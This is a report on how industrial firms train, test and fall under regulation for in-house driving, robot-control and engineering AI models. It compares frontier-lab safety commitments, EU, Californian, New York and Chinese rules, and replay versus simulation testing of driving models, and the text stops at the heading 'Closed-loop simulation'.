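# How carmakers, robot makers and manufacturers test and report on the AI models they train themselves

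## Which industrial firms train large models, and what AI labs have promised that they have not

Carmakers, robot makers and other manufacturers have for years put small machine-learning systems into their products, to spot lane markings or sort parts on a conveyor. Some now train much larger foundation models in-house. A foundation model is a neural network trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the outputs fit the examples. No engineer writes the rule by which such a program brakes for a cyclist, so nobody can check that rule by reading it.

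The best-known foundation models are the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They come from frontier labs, companies whose main business is building the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023 those labs have made a series of public promises about safety that very few industrial firms have made. The models that industrial firms train differ mainly in their output, which may be a path for a vehicle, movements for a robot, or text and code.

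### Driving models

Older driving software runs modules in sequence to detect objects, predict where they will go and plan a path. Engineers can test each module on its own. An end-to-end driving model replaces the modules with one trained network that turns sensor data into a driving path.

Rivian, an American maker of electric cars, has given one of the plainer public accounts of how a carmaker builds a large driving model. Grzelewski (2025), in *Rivian CEO says the EV maker’s new large driving model*, reported the launch of the company's Large Driving Model, which Rivian describes as "trained like a large language model". Rivian designs a data policy that customers' cars use to pick out important or unusual events on the road. It trains a large model on those events offline, distils it by training a smaller network to reproduce what the large one does, and installs the smaller network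 in the car.

Nvidia, which supplies chips and models to carmakers, has given figures for the same step. Nikkei Business' *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a sponsored account of a Japanese industry conference in September 2026, reports that Nvidia product director Matt Cragun presented Alpamayo 2 Super there. This driving model has 34 billion parameters and shrinks to about 2 billion for use in a vehicle, according to the same account. Alpamayo is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes in images and instructions and puts out movements, in this case a path for the car. A regulator can learn rather little about the vehicle from a test of the 34-billion-parameter version unless somebody repeats the test on the small one.

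Toyota's AI Vision Engine is harder to classify. Woven by Toyota, the carmaker's software subsidiary, unveiled it in April 2026 as a vision-language model, which describes what is happening in video (Woven by Toyota, 2026). WardsAuto, a trade publication whose reporter travelled to the launch at Toyota's expense, reported that Woven by Toyota is training the model from scratch and that Toyota wants to make it a core part of its next driver-assistance systems. It does not steer vehicles yet. SmartCitiesWorld reported that the company UCC Japan is trialling it with Toyota in Woven City, Toyota's test town near Mount Fuji. Toyota is also considering it for shops, airports and offices. In October 2026 Woven by Toyota announced a further phase of joint work with Waymo, the robotaxi company, so Toyota is bringing in outside expertise as well as developing its own.

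Other carmakers are at different stages. Tesla has trained its own driving networks for years and sells the result to private owners as Full Self-Driving (Supervised). In China, NIO updated its World Model in June 2026 to give what *A New Era for NIO* (Beresford, 2026) calls end-to-end control. GM folded the robotaxi developer Cruise into its driver-assistance work in 2025 and plans to let drivers look away from the road, first in the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ and then in other large SUVs and pickups (Walford, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*, 2026). Hyundai plans to put its in-house Atria AI into production in the second half of 2029, a year after it launches systems based on Nvidia's technology (Vimal, *Hyundai eyes 2029 launch for Atria AI driving system*, 2026).

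How much the law requires of these systems depends heavily on who is responsible for the driving. SAE International, an engineering standards body, classifies them into six levels on this basis.

| Level | Who drives |
|---|---|
| 0 | The human. The car may warn, or brake in an emergency. |
| 1 | The human, with help in either steering or speed. |
| 2 | The car steers and controls its speed, and the human supervises at all times. |
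| 3 | The car, under stated conditions. The human may look away but must take over on request. |
| 4 | The car, under stated conditions, and it reaches a safe stop without human help. |
| 5 | The car, wherever a human could drive. |

Level 2 is driver assistance. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems, and the "stated conditions" (roads, weather, speeds) make up the operational design domain. The levels define how the driver and the car divide the driving, whatever kind of software the car uses. Rivian planned hands-free assisted driving, which is Level 2, on 3.5 million miles of North American roads, and it intends the same line of models to reach Level 4 one day. A network could therefore move from driver assistance to automated driving with few changes to its design, even though responsibility for a crash would change greatly.

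### Robot control models

A robot control model works out each movement from camera images, whereas a traditional factory robot repeats a programmed path. In one common method, developers start with a vision-language model and reserve part of its vocabulary to represent actions. They then train it further on recordings of people operating a robot by remote control, until the model produces the actions a person would have taken.

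Toyota Research Institute and the robot maker Boston Dynamics trained a Large Behavior Model for Atlas, a humanoid robot. Boston Dynamics has published an unusually full technical description of it. Operators in virtual-reality headsets steer the robot through a task, staff check and label the recordings, and the teams train one network on all the tasks and evaluate it on a test suite. The network has 450 million parameters, far fewer than a frontier lab's language model. It takes in camera images, the robot's joint positions and a written instruction. Each time it runs, it predicts 48 steps of movement, which cover 1.6 seconds, and the robot generally carries out the first 24 before the network runs again. The network may therefore take most of a second to adjust the planned movements to a change in the scene.

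Boston Dynamics describes VLAs as a direction for further research and apparently reserves the term for models built on top of a vision-language model. The Atlas model already counts as a VLA under the functional definition used above, because it takes in images and instructions and outputs movements.

Early versions failed when a part fell on the floor or a bin lid closed. The teams recorded examples of recovery and retrained the network without changing the algorithm, and the new version could recover. The robot's behaviour can therefore change substantially while its hardware and program code stay the same, which is awkward for any approval based on inspecting either.

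Figure, a Californian start-up, ended a partnership with OpenAI in 2025 and trains its own vision-language-action model, Helix, for its humanoids. 1X is developing a model for NEO, a robot for private homes, and Agility Robotics trains controllers for Digit, which moves containers in warehouses. In homes, NEO will operate around people without the safety fences and trained staff that older industrial robots usually had.

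### Engineering and language models

Manufacturers also train or adapt models that do not directly control vehicles or robots. At the Hannover Messe trade fair, Siemens introduced the Eigen Engineering Agent, which it describes in *Industrial artificial intelligence* as a move "from assistance to autonomous execution". Siemens's Industrial Copilot generates code and diagnoses faults in response to plain-language requests. Foxconn, the electronics manufacturer, has trained a language model called FoxBrain, and Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars, has a family of language models called MiMo. Errors in such models can have physical effects indirectly, when an engineer trusts a wrong answer or a machine runs faulty code.

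### What the AI labs promised

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They promised to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, and to protect their model weights (the trained parameters) from theft. They also promised to help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities, to develop ways of marking AI-generated content, and to publish what each system can do, where it fails and what it is suitable for. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023, and Apple in 2024. Companies faced no penalty for breaking the commitments, as The Verge noted in *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*.

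The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) added a stopping rule. Each signatory promises to define thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, to explain how it will keep its models below them, and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot. Signatories also agreed to publish a safety framework covering all this before the February 2025 summit in Paris.

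By December 2025, twelve companies had published frontier AI safety policies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve describe safeguards for deployment and some form of accountability. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development. Under a typical policy, the lab tests whether a model could, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon, and it must add safeguards if the model is close to being able to. The most common concerns are weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. None of the twelve policies lists a vehicle or robot injuring a bystander among its main threats.

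The frameworks are also weaker than the Seoul text might suggest. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve against established practice in risk management and found commitments too vague for a reader to tell whether a company had kept them. The median score was about 18%, and a company that adopted the best practice of every competitor would score 54%.

Alongside the frameworks, labs publish a system card with each major model, which describes the tests they ran, the weaknesses they found and the safeguards they added. Some also let outside bodies test a model before release. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine AI companies, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly for its work with external testers, but no company got more than a C+ in that category. Any comparison with industrial firms should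 start from what the labs do in practice.

Some AI labs also promise less than they once did. Anthropic (2026) rewrote its policy on 24 February 2026 and, Semafor reported, dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research, partly because competitors would carry on regardless. By July, the Future of Life Institute judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pause pledges. But the labs' frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, so some of their voluntary commitments are becoming compulsory.

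### Industrial names among the signatories

The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) names the sixteen companies that signed at Seoul. Nine are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others are Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai from China. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, bringing the total to twenty (MLex, 2025). No carmaker or specialist robot maker is among the twenty or on the White House list.

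Samsung Electronics, the one large manufacturer of consumer goods on the Seoul list, later published a five-page *AI Safety Framework* for AI that runs on its own devices. The framework describes how Samsung documents data and models, scores models on public benchmarks for toxicity, bias and truthfulness, and has a red team attack them in an isolated test environment. It sets no threshold for intolerable risk and no condition under which Samsung would withhold a model, although these were the core of the Seoul commitments. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* therefore mentions the document separately from its list of published frontier policies.

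*AI Ethics*, which Samsung updated in June 2026, suggests a reason. In it, the company counts the framework towards a different promise, the Seoul AI Business Pledge, and does not mention the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Companies signed the pledge a day after the Frontier Commitments, at a separate forum. *Commitment to Responsible AI Development*, in Asia Business Daily, lists LG AI Research, part of another industrial group, among the signatories. The pledge concerns cooperation with safety institutes and the labelling of AI-generated content. Samsung's framework, a five-page description of internal process, may well satisfy the pledge, but it falls short of the Frontier Commitments.

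The Seoul commitments apply only to "highly capable general-purpose AI models or systems" that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and the White House commitments covered generative models more powerful than the frontier of 2023, as JD Supra explained. The absence of Toyota and Rivian from the signatories therefore does not imply a refusal. If Rivian signed the Seoul text, it would have no obligations for its Large Driving Model. Of the models described above, only the language models of firms such as Xiaomi come close to meeting the definition.

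Ownership makes the boundary even less clear. SpaceX, which builds rockets and satellites, has owned xAI since February 2026, so a manufacturer now controls a Seoul signatory. The Future of Life Institute gave xAI an F. Amazon, which owns the robotaxi maker Zoox, and Google, whose parent company owns Waymo, also signed, but their commitments don't cover the driving models because the definition excludes such models.

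### Product rules in place of promises

A car has to meet vehicle-safety rules no matter who trained the network inside it. In the United States, carmakers self-certify that their vehicles meet the standards, and the regulator checks afterwards. In Europe, an authority grants type approval before sale. Industrial robots come under machinery rules. Unlike the labs' pledges, these rules are legally binding, and a regulator can force a recall. But they apply to a product with a stated use, and many of them predate the use of foundation models in cars.

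The AI labs' commitments are meant to ensure that a model is tested before release, that somebody outside the company checks the result, that the company stops at a set level of risk, and that the public learns what the tests found. Product-safety regulation may serve the same purposes for some industrial models. On several of these points, a driving model in an approved car could do better than a frontier language model. An engineering agent that writes code for a chemical plant may fall under no comparable rule. A vehicle regulator could have authority over Toyota's AI Vision Engine when it is part of a driver-assistance system, but not when the same network analyses video from an airport.

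## How AI laws apply to a model trained by an industrial firm

Some AI laws apply to a model because it is large and can do many things, whatever product it is used in. Others apply to a product, such as a car or robot, because a fault in its AI could injure somebody. As of late 2026, most industrial models are too small or too specialised to fall under the first kind of law. The EU's AI Act leaves vehicles largely to their own safety rules, and since July it has done the same for machinery. Manufacturers that train language models are the most likely to have direct duties, which are mostly paperwork.

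### Training compute

Most laws about models sort them by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Compute is a rough stand-in for capability, with the practical advantage that a firm can estimate it before training starts. A common approximation is:

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is one unit of training data. In text it is a word or part of a word, and in driving video it might be a small patch of an image. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

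For a driving model with 10 billion parameters and 5 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × 10¹⁰ × (5 × 10¹²), or 3 × 10²³ operations. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* (2025) describes an example from the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. The formula reproduces that example's figure of 7.5 × 10²² operations.

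A firm can also estimate training compute from its hardware use. In another of the Commission's examples, a developer trains a 1-billion-parameter model for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, using a total of 6.5 × 10²³ operations. That implies about 4.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on each chip, roughly half of an H100's peak speed. This model took twice as much compute as the driving model, which has ten times as many parameters.

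The formula is less reliable for vehicle and robot models than for text models. Engineers choose how finely to divide video into tokens, so the same recordings can yield very different token counts. The formula also omits the computation used to generate practice runs when a model learns by trial and error in simulation.

### Europe's duties for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act places duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models", roughly what engineers call foundation models. Under the indicative test in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. An earlier working paper had suggested a threshold of 10²², according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. The lower threshold would have covered the 3.8-billion-parameter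 example.

Neither half of the test is conclusive. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a model above the threshold may not count as general-purpose if it lacks "significant generality", while a smaller one may count if it competently performs a wide range of tasks. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from Technology's Legal Edge, notes that the guidelines don't define "significant generality", though they give weather modelling as an example of a task too narrow to count. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they do not bind the courts.

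The example driving model was trained with about three times the threshold compute, but it falls outside the indicative test because it outputs a path rather than language, images or video. If its maker also trained it to explain its decisions in words, it would meet the output condition. The maker would then have to argue that driving is a narrow task, which looks like a good argument. PPC Land quotes the AI governance specialist Luiza Jarovsky, who pointed to a passage in the guidelines under which a text-generating model above 10²³ can fall outside the general-purpose category if its developer trained it for a narrow task.

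Robot controllers are usually smaller. Boston Dynamics' Atlas model has 450 million parameters and would need about 37 trillion tokens of training data to reach 10²³ operations. Under a separate Commission rule, a robot maker that modifies another company's general-purpose vision-language model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

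Suppose a supplier trains a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.3 × 10²³ operations. A robot maker then turns it into a vision-language-action model (VLA) by training it on another 50 billion tokens of robot recordings. This takes 2.1 × 10²¹ operations, less than 2% of the original training compute. The robot maker would need to train on about a trillion tokens to cross the one-third threshold. The supplier probably has duties as a provider, and the robot maker has none.

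Toyota's AI Vision Engine is more likely than either of these to count as a general-purpose model, because it generates language and Toyota is considering uses well beyond cars. If training takes more than 10²³ operations, Toyota would struggle to argue that the model has one narrow purpose. Selling cars in Europe with the model inside would be enough to trigger the duties for general-purpose models, because the Commission treats a model as placed on the market even when its developer offers it only as part of another system. The AI Act's special treatment of vehicles concerns high-risk AI *systems*, and it does not appear to remove the duties on a general-purpose *model* inside one.

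An engineering language model is the clearest example of an industrial model that the law could cover. Training one with 30 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²³ operations, and the model can write code, diagnose faults and answer questions. Keeping it in-house does not necessarily exempt it, because the Commission also counts internal use that is essential to providing a product or service to others. A model that writes the control code for machines on sale could well qualify.

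The duties are modest. A provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Some open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. None of the duties requires a manufacturer to find out whether its model gives dangerous engineering advice.

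The Act requires safety testing only for models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate smaller models whose capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, test them adversarially, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The example driving model would have to be trained on about 170 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ operations, and the presumption would apply only if it were also a general-purpose model.

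These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the European Union's AI Act in July 2026. It gives the European Commission's AI Office exclusive authority over AI systems whose maker also trained the underlying general-purpose model, unless the system relates to a product such as a vehicle or machine. A company that sells both a robot and an office assistant built on its own language model could therefore have a different regulator for each.

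### The American thresholds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, sets its threshold at a thousand times Europe's indicative figure. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations is a frontier model, and whoever trains one is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

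The law has no exemption for manufacturers. Its broad definition of AI models includes those whose outputs influence "physical or virtual environments", and any big carmaker's revenue is many times the law's threshold. But the example driving model used only about 1/330 of the threshold for compute, and it is not designed for general output.

A manufacturer would not become a frontier developer under SB 53 merely by adapting a large model that someone else trained. The law adds up the compute from the original training and from later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, but it defines a developer by how much compute that person used or intends to use. A robot maker that downloads a model trained with 10²⁶ operations and uses a thousandth as much compute to adapt it is therefore not a frontier developer.

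Google and Waymo have the same parent, so California combines their revenues when deciding whether Google is a large developer, but this does not make Waymo itself a frontier developer.

A carmaker that crossed the compute threshold with a sufficiently general model would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarise its assessments, but SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes many of the risks people worry about in cars. The definition requires death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a model that evades control, or unsupervised conduct that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or assault. A perception fault that kills one cyclist would be too small to qualify. A bad software update that causes hundreds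 of separate crashes might not qualify either, because the crashes may not count as a single incident and careless driving does not normally amount to murder.

An earlier version of the bill was broader. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis, the bill's sponsors met opponents' concerns by dropping foundation models below the compute threshold, raising the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and removing independent audits. The final act still contains a finding that smaller models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The threshold could change, because California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) still treated the law's implementation as incomplete.

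New York has copied most of this in its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, the act defines a frontier model by the same 10²⁶ compute threshold. It applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. A model running in a car in New York could presumably count as "operating" there, but the act would cover it only if it also met the compute threshold.

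In March 2026, New York's governor signed an amendment to the RAISE Act that adopted California's $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). Illinois has since enacted its own frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

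Congress has passed nothing comparable. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act would cover any entity, including a carmaker, that has trained a foundation model using more than 10²⁶ operations (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*). *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Trahan, sets out tiers with increasing duties. Developers enter the large tier with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of specified spending. For the very large tier, the revenue threshold is $5 billion and the spending threshold is $10 billion. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor, described the bill's targets as a "handful of companies" in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

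Representative Lori Trahan has since revised that bill, the FRONTIER Act, and it now competes with two others. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) compares all three. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The revised FRONTIER Act would create a regulator without binding federal safety standards. All three bills target advanced or frontier models, and nothing in the comparison concerns vehicles or robots. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would matter a great deal to a carmaker if the bill counted it as a developer, but that seems unlikely in a bill about frontier models.

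### Public AI services in China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services have been in force since August 2023 and contain no compute threshold. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. A company that uses a model only internally is exempt.

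The measures apply to carmakers' voice assistants. Li Auto, for example, registered Mind GPT, the model behind its in-car assistant, in 2024. The measures do not cover the network that steers the same car, because it generates no content for the public. Since they mainly govern content, registering an assistant involves no test of how the car drives.

### Products in the EU AI Act

The AI Act's heaviest requirements for products apply to "high-risk" systems. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if one of the EU laws in Annex I requires an outside body to assess a product before sale, and the system is either that product or a safety component of it.

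The Digital Omnibus changed the definition of a safety component. An AI system now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used only for convenience, automation, performance or quality control do not qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A driving model easily meets the definition because it can kill people if it chooses a wrong path.

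Whether a robot's vision-language-action model (VLA) is high-risk is less clear. Its purpose may be automation, such as moving boxes, but a badly timed swing of the arm could injure a worker. The Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment only for certain types of machine and component, including some machine-learning components that perform safety functions. A robot maker could put a conventional safety controller around the VLA and argue that the controller performs the safety function, so the VLA is not high-risk. The strength of that argument depends on what the controller can prevent.

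For high-risk systems, the consequences depend on which section of Annex I lists the product law. Section A lists laws that follow the EU's New Legislative Framework, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices. These laws set general safety requirements, and manufacturers show that they have met them, often by following technical standards. The AI Act has the same structure, so legislators could add its requirements to the existing assessment. The added requirements cover risk management, training data, documentation, automatic logs, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

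Cars have been in Section B from the start, along with aircraft, trains and marine equipment. Authorities in these sectors already approved products before sale against detailed technical rules, many of which, for vehicles, come from the United Nations. A separate AI assessment would have interfered with that system. Recital 44 of the Omnibus gives the reasoning for aviation, which is that the Commission should consider the AI requirements when it writes aviation rules, "without interfering with existing governance, conformity assessment and enforcement mechanisms".

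Under Article 2(2) of the AI Act, only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 apply to high-risk systems in Section B products. Most of Articles 102 to 112 amend other laws to require the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it next makes rules on AI safety components in those sectors. A driving model can therefore be "high-risk" without its maker having to meet any of the Act's requirements on data, logging or robustness. The Commission has no deadline for taking those requirements into account in vehicle rules.

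Article 60a, which the Omnibus added, lets each member state choose whether to allow companies to test high-risk AI for Section B products in real conditions before sale. Companies must test under a plan agreed with the national authority.

### Machinery moves to Section B

Machinery was originally in Section A. The Machinery Regulation moved to Section B on 27 July 2026, three days after the EU published the Omnibus in its Official Journal. The usual reason for Section B hardly applies, since machinery law already follows the New Legislative Framework and had no approval system like that for cars. Legislators instead cited the "specific nature" of the sector, possible overlaps and the need for simpler rules. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, a German body concerned with occupational safety and technical standards, says legislators introduced the amendment at short notice and that it long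 remained contentious.

The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk requirements. They now apply to AI in products from 2 August 2028, a year later than before. They apply to stand-alone uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. The Annex III date could apply to an engineering model if a customer used it as a safety component in running an electricity or water network.

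The AI Act's requirements no longer apply directly to machinery, so the Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can veto. The delegated act must reflect the AI Act's relevant requirements for high-risk systems and its provisions on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Robot makers can therefore expect definite AI requirements by that date, whereas carmakers know only that the Commission will take such requirements into account at some point.

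Robots that are toys or medical devices remain in Section A. For Section A products, if a manufacturer sold the first unit of a type of system before August 2028, the Omnibus lets it keep selling that type without meeting the new requirements until the design changes significantly. Regulators will have to decide whether the kind of retraining that taught Atlas to recover from mistakes counts as such a change.

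The table shows how the three example models come out as the law stands in December 2026.

| | Driving model | Robot VLA | Engineering language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters and tokens | 10 billion; 5 trillion | 7 billion; 3 trillion by the supplier, 50 billion by the robot maker | 30 billion; 5 trillion |
| Training operations | 3 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²³ by the supplier, 2.1 × 10²¹ by the robot maker | 9 × 10²³ |
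| EU general-purpose model | Probably not: it puts out a path and has a narrow task | Not for the robot maker; probably for the supplier | Yes, if on the EU market |
| EU systemic risk (10²⁵) | No | No | No, unless the Commission designates it |
| SB 53 and RAISE (10²⁶) | No | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act, July version (10²⁶) | No | No | No |
| China's registration | No | No | Only as a public service that could influence opinion |
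| EU product route | High-risk, Section B; vehicle rules apply instead | Possibly high-risk, Section B; new machinery requirements by August 2028 | Usually none, unless it is a safety component |

### The dispute over machinery

German industry had pressed for the change, with support from Chancellor Friedrich Merz. Bracy reports in *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* that Merz told German chief executives in April 2026 he would push, where possible, "to exempt industrial AI from the current regulatory straightjacket".

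In *AI omnibus* (2026), the trade association DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the end of "double conformity assessment" under the AI Act and machinery law. Drawing on a study from the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute, it estimated that a typical small or medium-sized firm would save up to €600,000 in its first year. Many of the companies that train their own large models are not small, so the estimate may not apply to them.

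Under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, a manufacturer of a Section A product follows the assessment procedure in its product law, and that procedure includes the AI requirements, so "double assessment" also overstates what the Act required. Recital 37 of the Omnibus says that the AI Act complements product law "without duplicating" it, and cites provisions that let firms include AI risks in their existing risk and quality management. Manufacturers can argue more convincingly that a single procedure can still involve two sets of requirements, with two sets of standards and guidance to reconcile. Recital 42 of the Omnibus itself says that applying both laws to machinery "might lead to overlaps".

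Consumer groups object mainly to what replaces the old requirements. Agustin Reyna, director general of the European consumer organisation BEUC, accused legislators of "removing critical AI systems from the rules" and of relying on future delegated acts that could weaken safeguards, Bracy reports. Supporters can reply that the Commission's discretion is limited, because the European Union requires the delegated act on machinery to ensure a level of protection consistent with the AI Act and names the provisions that the delegated act must reflect.

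That answers much of BEUC's objection, but the list has at least one gap that matters to robot makers. Article 25 of the AI Act requires a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's maker on the information and technical access the maker needs. The article no longer applies to machinery, and the delegated act does not have to reflect it. The Commission could perhaps cover this another way. If it doesn't, a robot maker that builds on another company's vision-language model will have to rely on its contract and on the documentation that providers of general-purpose models must supply. That documentation has to describe the model's capabilities and limitations, but it may not give a robot maker enough access to find out why an arm moved the wrong way.

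The move also changes less for manufacturers in the short term than either side suggests. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* concludes that, in principle, a manufacturer will not need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act. But a learned controller still has to meet machinery law. Linklaters' *Omnibus Agreement* (2026) likewise says the change leaves machinery makers with the obligations in their own sector's law. Until machinery has its own AI standards, makers can use the AI Act's standards to show they meet the new requirements. Where no suitable standard exists, Ahmadi and Haas (2026) advise manufacturers to assess the risks anyway against the current state of science and technology, partly because they may be liable if somebody is hurt.

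## How carmakers test driving models before release

A carmaker relies mostly on its own tests to decide whether a newly trained driving model drives well enough to release. These tests usually start with inexpensive checks on recorded data and end with the model driving a real car in traffic, though developers go back and forth between the stages.

| Test | What goes in | What testers measure | What it misses |
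|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Sensor recordings of human drives | Distance between the model's path and the human's | The consequences of the model's own mistakes |
| Closed-loop simulation | A virtual town with simulated traffic | Route completion, collisions, broken traffic rules | Ways in which real streets differ from the virtual town |
| Learned simulation | Scenes generated by a neural network, often from real drives | The same, across many variations of a scene | Events that the generating network gets wrong |
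| Silent running | Live sensor data in customers' cars | Disagreements between the model and the driver | What would have happened if the model had been driving |
| Closed track | A real car, dummies and staged hazards | Braking, clearance, impact speed | Hazards that nobody thought to stage |
| Public road with a safety driver | Real traffic | Interventions, near misses, collisions | Very rare events, and the outcome without the safety driver |

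### Why replay scores mislead

In a replay test, developers feed the model a recorded drive and have it plan its path at each moment for the next few seconds. They then measure how far that path is from the one the human driver took. The average displacement error is the mean distance between the two paths over those seconds, and the final displacement error is the distance between them at the end. The test is cheap and repeatable, so developers can run it on every new version.

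In replay, however, the car never follows the model's predicted path. Suppose a model steers half a degree too far left at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph), so that it drifts about 17 centimetres each second. In replay this looks like a small error, because the next image comes from the human's car, which is still in the middle of the lane. On a real road, the middle of the car would be over the lane marking after ten seconds unless the model corrected the drift. It may fail to do so, because human drivers seldom drift like this and the training data therefore contain few recoveries. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that replay cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or the ability to recover.

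Replay also treats one driver's choice as the right answer. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that a recorded path is just one person's response to one situation. A model that waits at a junction where the human went ahead may score lower, even if waiting was safe.

A model can score well on replay even with no view of the road. *DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) describes earlier work in which simple networks with no sensor input beat the best methods on trajectory error in nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives. This is possible because a car's current speed and acceleration largely determine where it will be a few seconds later.

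*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, a 2026 paper by Wang, Jiang and colleagues at the car-parts supplier Bosch, collects published results for seven driving models that had both a replay error and a score from simulated driving. UniAD had the smallest replay error, 0.73, but the second-worst driving score, 37.7 out of 100. Hydra-NeXt had a larger error, 0.92, and the best driving score, 65.9. The model with by far the largest error also had the worst driving score, so a very large replay error may still be a useful warning.

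A better kind of replay checks the predicted path against safety rules. The NAVSIM benchmark takes a four-second path, lays it over the recorded traffic and calculates:

score = no collision × stays on the road × (5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort) / 12

The first two terms multiply everything else, so a path that causes a crash or leaves the road can score zero however comfortable it is. Across eight models, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between this score and simulated driving, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Eight is a small sample, and the recorded traffic still does not react to the car.

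The average can also hide serious failures. DiffusionDrive, a leading model, averages 88.1 on NAVSIM, but Sural and Rajkumar found that it scored zero on 653 of 12,146 scenes, or 5.4%. In those scenes its path hit something, left the road or went in the wrong direction. Their modifications cut the number of zero scores to 340.

### Closed-loop simulation

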